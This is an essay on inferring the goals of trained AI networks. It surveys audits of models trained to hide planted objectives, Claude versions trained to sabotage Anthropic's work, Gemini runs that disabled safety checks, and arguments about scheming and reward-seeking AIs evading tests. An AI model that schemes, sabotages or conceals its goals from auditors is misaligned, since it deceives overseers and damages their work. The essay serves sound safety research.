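Even a perfect map would be evidence only about beliefs, because a system can know where the goal square is without wanting to get there. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes this point about much of the current work on interpreting networks. If a network represents an earthquake, it may believe that one has happened, or it may have the goal of causing one. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To know what a system will do, researchers have to find out which statements it represents and what attitude it has to each, such as belief or a goal. Chalmers would like tools that keep a running log of a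 system's most important attitudes, but he regards this as a long-term project.

He compares the task with two philosophical projects from the 1970s. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis asked the same question but gave the interpreter every physical fact about the person. Researchers with access to a network's settings are in the position of Lewis's interpreter. They have all the facts they could need but still lack a way to get from those facts to an interpretation.

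### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can check their methods on a model whose goal somebody already knows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues described such a test, called an auditing game. They trained a model to seek high scores in unintended ways and to conceal this, then asked four teams who didn't know about the training to investigate. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

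A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The most important tools were those for reading the network's internal activity and searching its training data. The developers had used this game to improve the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

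Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models for a broader test. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. Further training taught the models not to admit to their behaviours. An investigator, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

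| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

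The best tools helped the investigator work out what to test. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An investigator limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to pretend to work for Anthropic. When the model was made to write a user's message, it often invented users who said they worked there. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models. "It gives balanced feedback" and "it flatters Anthropic's researchers" lead to different predictions only when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher, so the investigator had to test that condition to tell which was right.

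Tools can also support false ascriptions. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and investigators wasted time on these. Another model was supposed to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but investigators took it for a desire to please the user, which also fit the evidence.

Success depended heavily on how the models had been trained to hide their planted behaviour. On average across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, which had been trained on example conversations and more strongly trained against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A method that works on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another, and nobody knows which kind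 is most like a goal that a future model might acquire without anyone planting it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to evade audits, and mixed them with two ordinary versions. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent alone flagged only one saboteur. Its reports on individual conversations had usually noted the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence disappeared when the agent averaged thousands of conversations. As with the mouse that always goes right, averaging gave little weight to the rare cases that distinguished the goal ascriptions.

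Before the audit, they also checked where the sabotage occurred. All the saboteurs had learned it from coding tasks at Anthropic set in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and one had also learned it from questions and answers about Anthropic's work.

| New task | About Anthropic's work? | In the familiar coding format? | What the saboteurs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own coding tasks | Yes | Yes | Sometimes sabotaged them blatantly |
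| Questions about Anthropic's work | Yes | No | Gave more flawed answers, even if trained only on coding |
| Customers' tasks in Claude Code | No | Yes | Sabotaged some of them |
| Other coding tasks | No | No | Behaved much like the ordinary versions |

"It wants to harm Anthropic" predicts the results in the first two rows but not the third. "It spoils work in Claude Code" predicts the results in the first and third rows but not the second. Even people who deliberately plant a goal in a model may not know which goal they planted until they test it in new conditions.

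Goals that arise by accident may be harder to find. Brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small part of a network and leaves traces there that researchers can detect. Xu and Rivera found that a classifier could tell from a network's activity whether its extra training had scored one word in each answer or every word. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such concentrated trace.

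Researchers have also tested ordinary models, in which no one deliberately planted a goal. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs designed to tempt them into sabotage. Many of these cases were due to overeagerness, as the models either got carried away with a role or tried too hard to finish a task. If a model disabled a safety check that was blocking its work, "it wants to sabotage the project" and "it wants to finish at any cost" could both fit. The two ascriptions would predict different behavior if the check were not in the way, because only a model that wanted sabotage would still have a reason to disable it.

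### What training would select for

An observer who knows how a system was trained can ask which goals that training would have favoured. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a method for this. They treat a trained network as a collection of patterns of computation, each influencing some of its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high reward. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about a certain result. Like Dennett, they use talk of motivations to predict behaviour, without claiming that the network contains anything structured like a motivation.

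They apply the method to an AI that learns to write code. Its reward depends on how many automatic tests the code passes and on a score from another network. If some tests are faulty, an AI that wants only to write correct code will fail them and earn less reward than one that wants to pass every test. The developers' intended goal can therefore be at a disadvantage even though they designed the reward to promote it.

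Selection can count against a goal like this one, but many other goals would lead to the highest reward. Mallen and Shlegeris sort those goals into three categories.

| Motivation | Why it does well in training | What it predicts after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking, such as wanting reward | It aims directly at what training selects for | The AI probably goes on doing whatever training would reward |
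| Scheming, or wanting some long-term result | Behaving well now lets the AI keep its influence and use it later | The AI tries to gain power |
| A kludge, or mixture of narrower motivations | Each one suits some of the training tasks | It depends on the mixture, and may be much like training |

An AI that wants reward for its own sake, one that wants to keep its influence after release, and one that wants only to be good could all behave the same way throughout training. Developers therefore couldn't tell which one they had, even if they understood the reward perfectly. They could test for the reward-seeker by convincingly offering the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. The other two should refuse, so a refusal wouldn't show whether the AI wants to be good, which is the best outcome, or wants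 to keep its influence, which is the worst.

When several goals do equally well, people often favour the simplest. A network might need fewer parameters to represent a single general motivation, such as wanting reward, than dozens of separate habits, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A counting argument then favours schemers over fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well in training, whereas few goals amount to wanting reward.

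Counting arguments depend heavily on what they assume about how likely training is to produce each goal. Suppose that 1,000 long-term goals would lead to scheming and only one goal amounts to wanting reward. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the odds of a schemer are 1,000 to one. But if each long-term goal takes ten more bits to represent than wanting reward does, and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces it, then each is about a thousandth as likely as wanting reward, and the odds are roughly even. This example supports an objection from one reader of the essay, who said that counting arguments are invalid unless they start from what neural networks tend to learn.

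How easily a network learns a goal can also differ from how briefly we can describe it. "It wants the coin" is as short in English as "it wants to go right", but the CoinRun agent learned something closer to the second. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't use description length to distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite goal. Knowing which goals networks learn most easily could help distinguish the two, but that requires evidence from trained networks.

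A preference for speed in training may have the opposite effect. A schemer has to work out that behaving well in training will serve its long-term goal, and then work out which behaviour will be rewarded. A reward-seeker can skip the first step, and an AI with a suitable habit can skip both, so training that favours short calculations will tend to favour habits. But habits may lose influence as training becomes more varied, because whenever an AI meets a task for which it has no habit, any general motivation that leads it to the right action will be strengthened. The outcome therefore depends partly on how many kinds of task and reward the developers use.

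Training doesn't always find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If an AI loses reward for an early, clumsy attempt at cheating, it may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Current models also keep many tendencies from their first stage of training, on human text. Developers add another kind of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. This removes bad goals that show up in tests, but it can favour an AI that hides them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when AIs reflect on their goals or influence one another after release, and that reflection might matter most.

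Knowing how a model was trained therefore helps more with listing candidate goals than with choosing among them. Observing its behaviour can narrow the list. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. If that is right, we can now predict some misbehaviour that used to look like unrelated faults by assuming that models want to do well in training and tests.

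### Does the design stance do the work?

Most of this evidence comes from the design stance. Clear examples are asking what training would select for and searching the training data. Probing a network is another example, since it helps show what part of the network has come to do. Even experiments on behaviour often begin with facts about design. For example, Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had put it at the end of every training level.

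Dennett's account allows us to use facts about a system's origin to choose between interpretations. To interpret a mouse that sees a cat and some cheese, he relied partly on the mouse's needs and on natural selection having designed it well, so he was already using the design stance.

But in his examples the intentional stance usually comes first. Someone playing a chess computer can assume that it is trying to win, because people built it to win and the rules limit what else it could do. The player needs to think about the program only if it starts making strange moves. An observer of a trained network can't safely wait for strange behaviour, because the goal that best fits the network's record may depend on an accident of training, like the position of the coin. If the first failure could be a catastrophe, the observer has to study the design while every prediction is still coming true.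 The intentional stance is therefore not enough by itself to predict behaviour in new conditions.

The design stance isn't sufficient either, because nobody can follow how each training step changes billions of settings. Mallen and Shlegeris avoid this problem by using the intentional stance to work out what training would produce. They ask what a competent system with a given motivation would do, and whether doing it would earn reward. For example, they conclude that training would favour an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, because such an AI would behave well to keep its influence. They can conclude this without knowing which actions it would take.

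Predicting what the delivery drone will do also takes both stances. The neighbour would not suspect that the drone wanted weight on mats until an engineer mentioned the pressure mats used in training. But to see why the drone might pick up a brick, the neighbour would have to ask what something with that goal would do.
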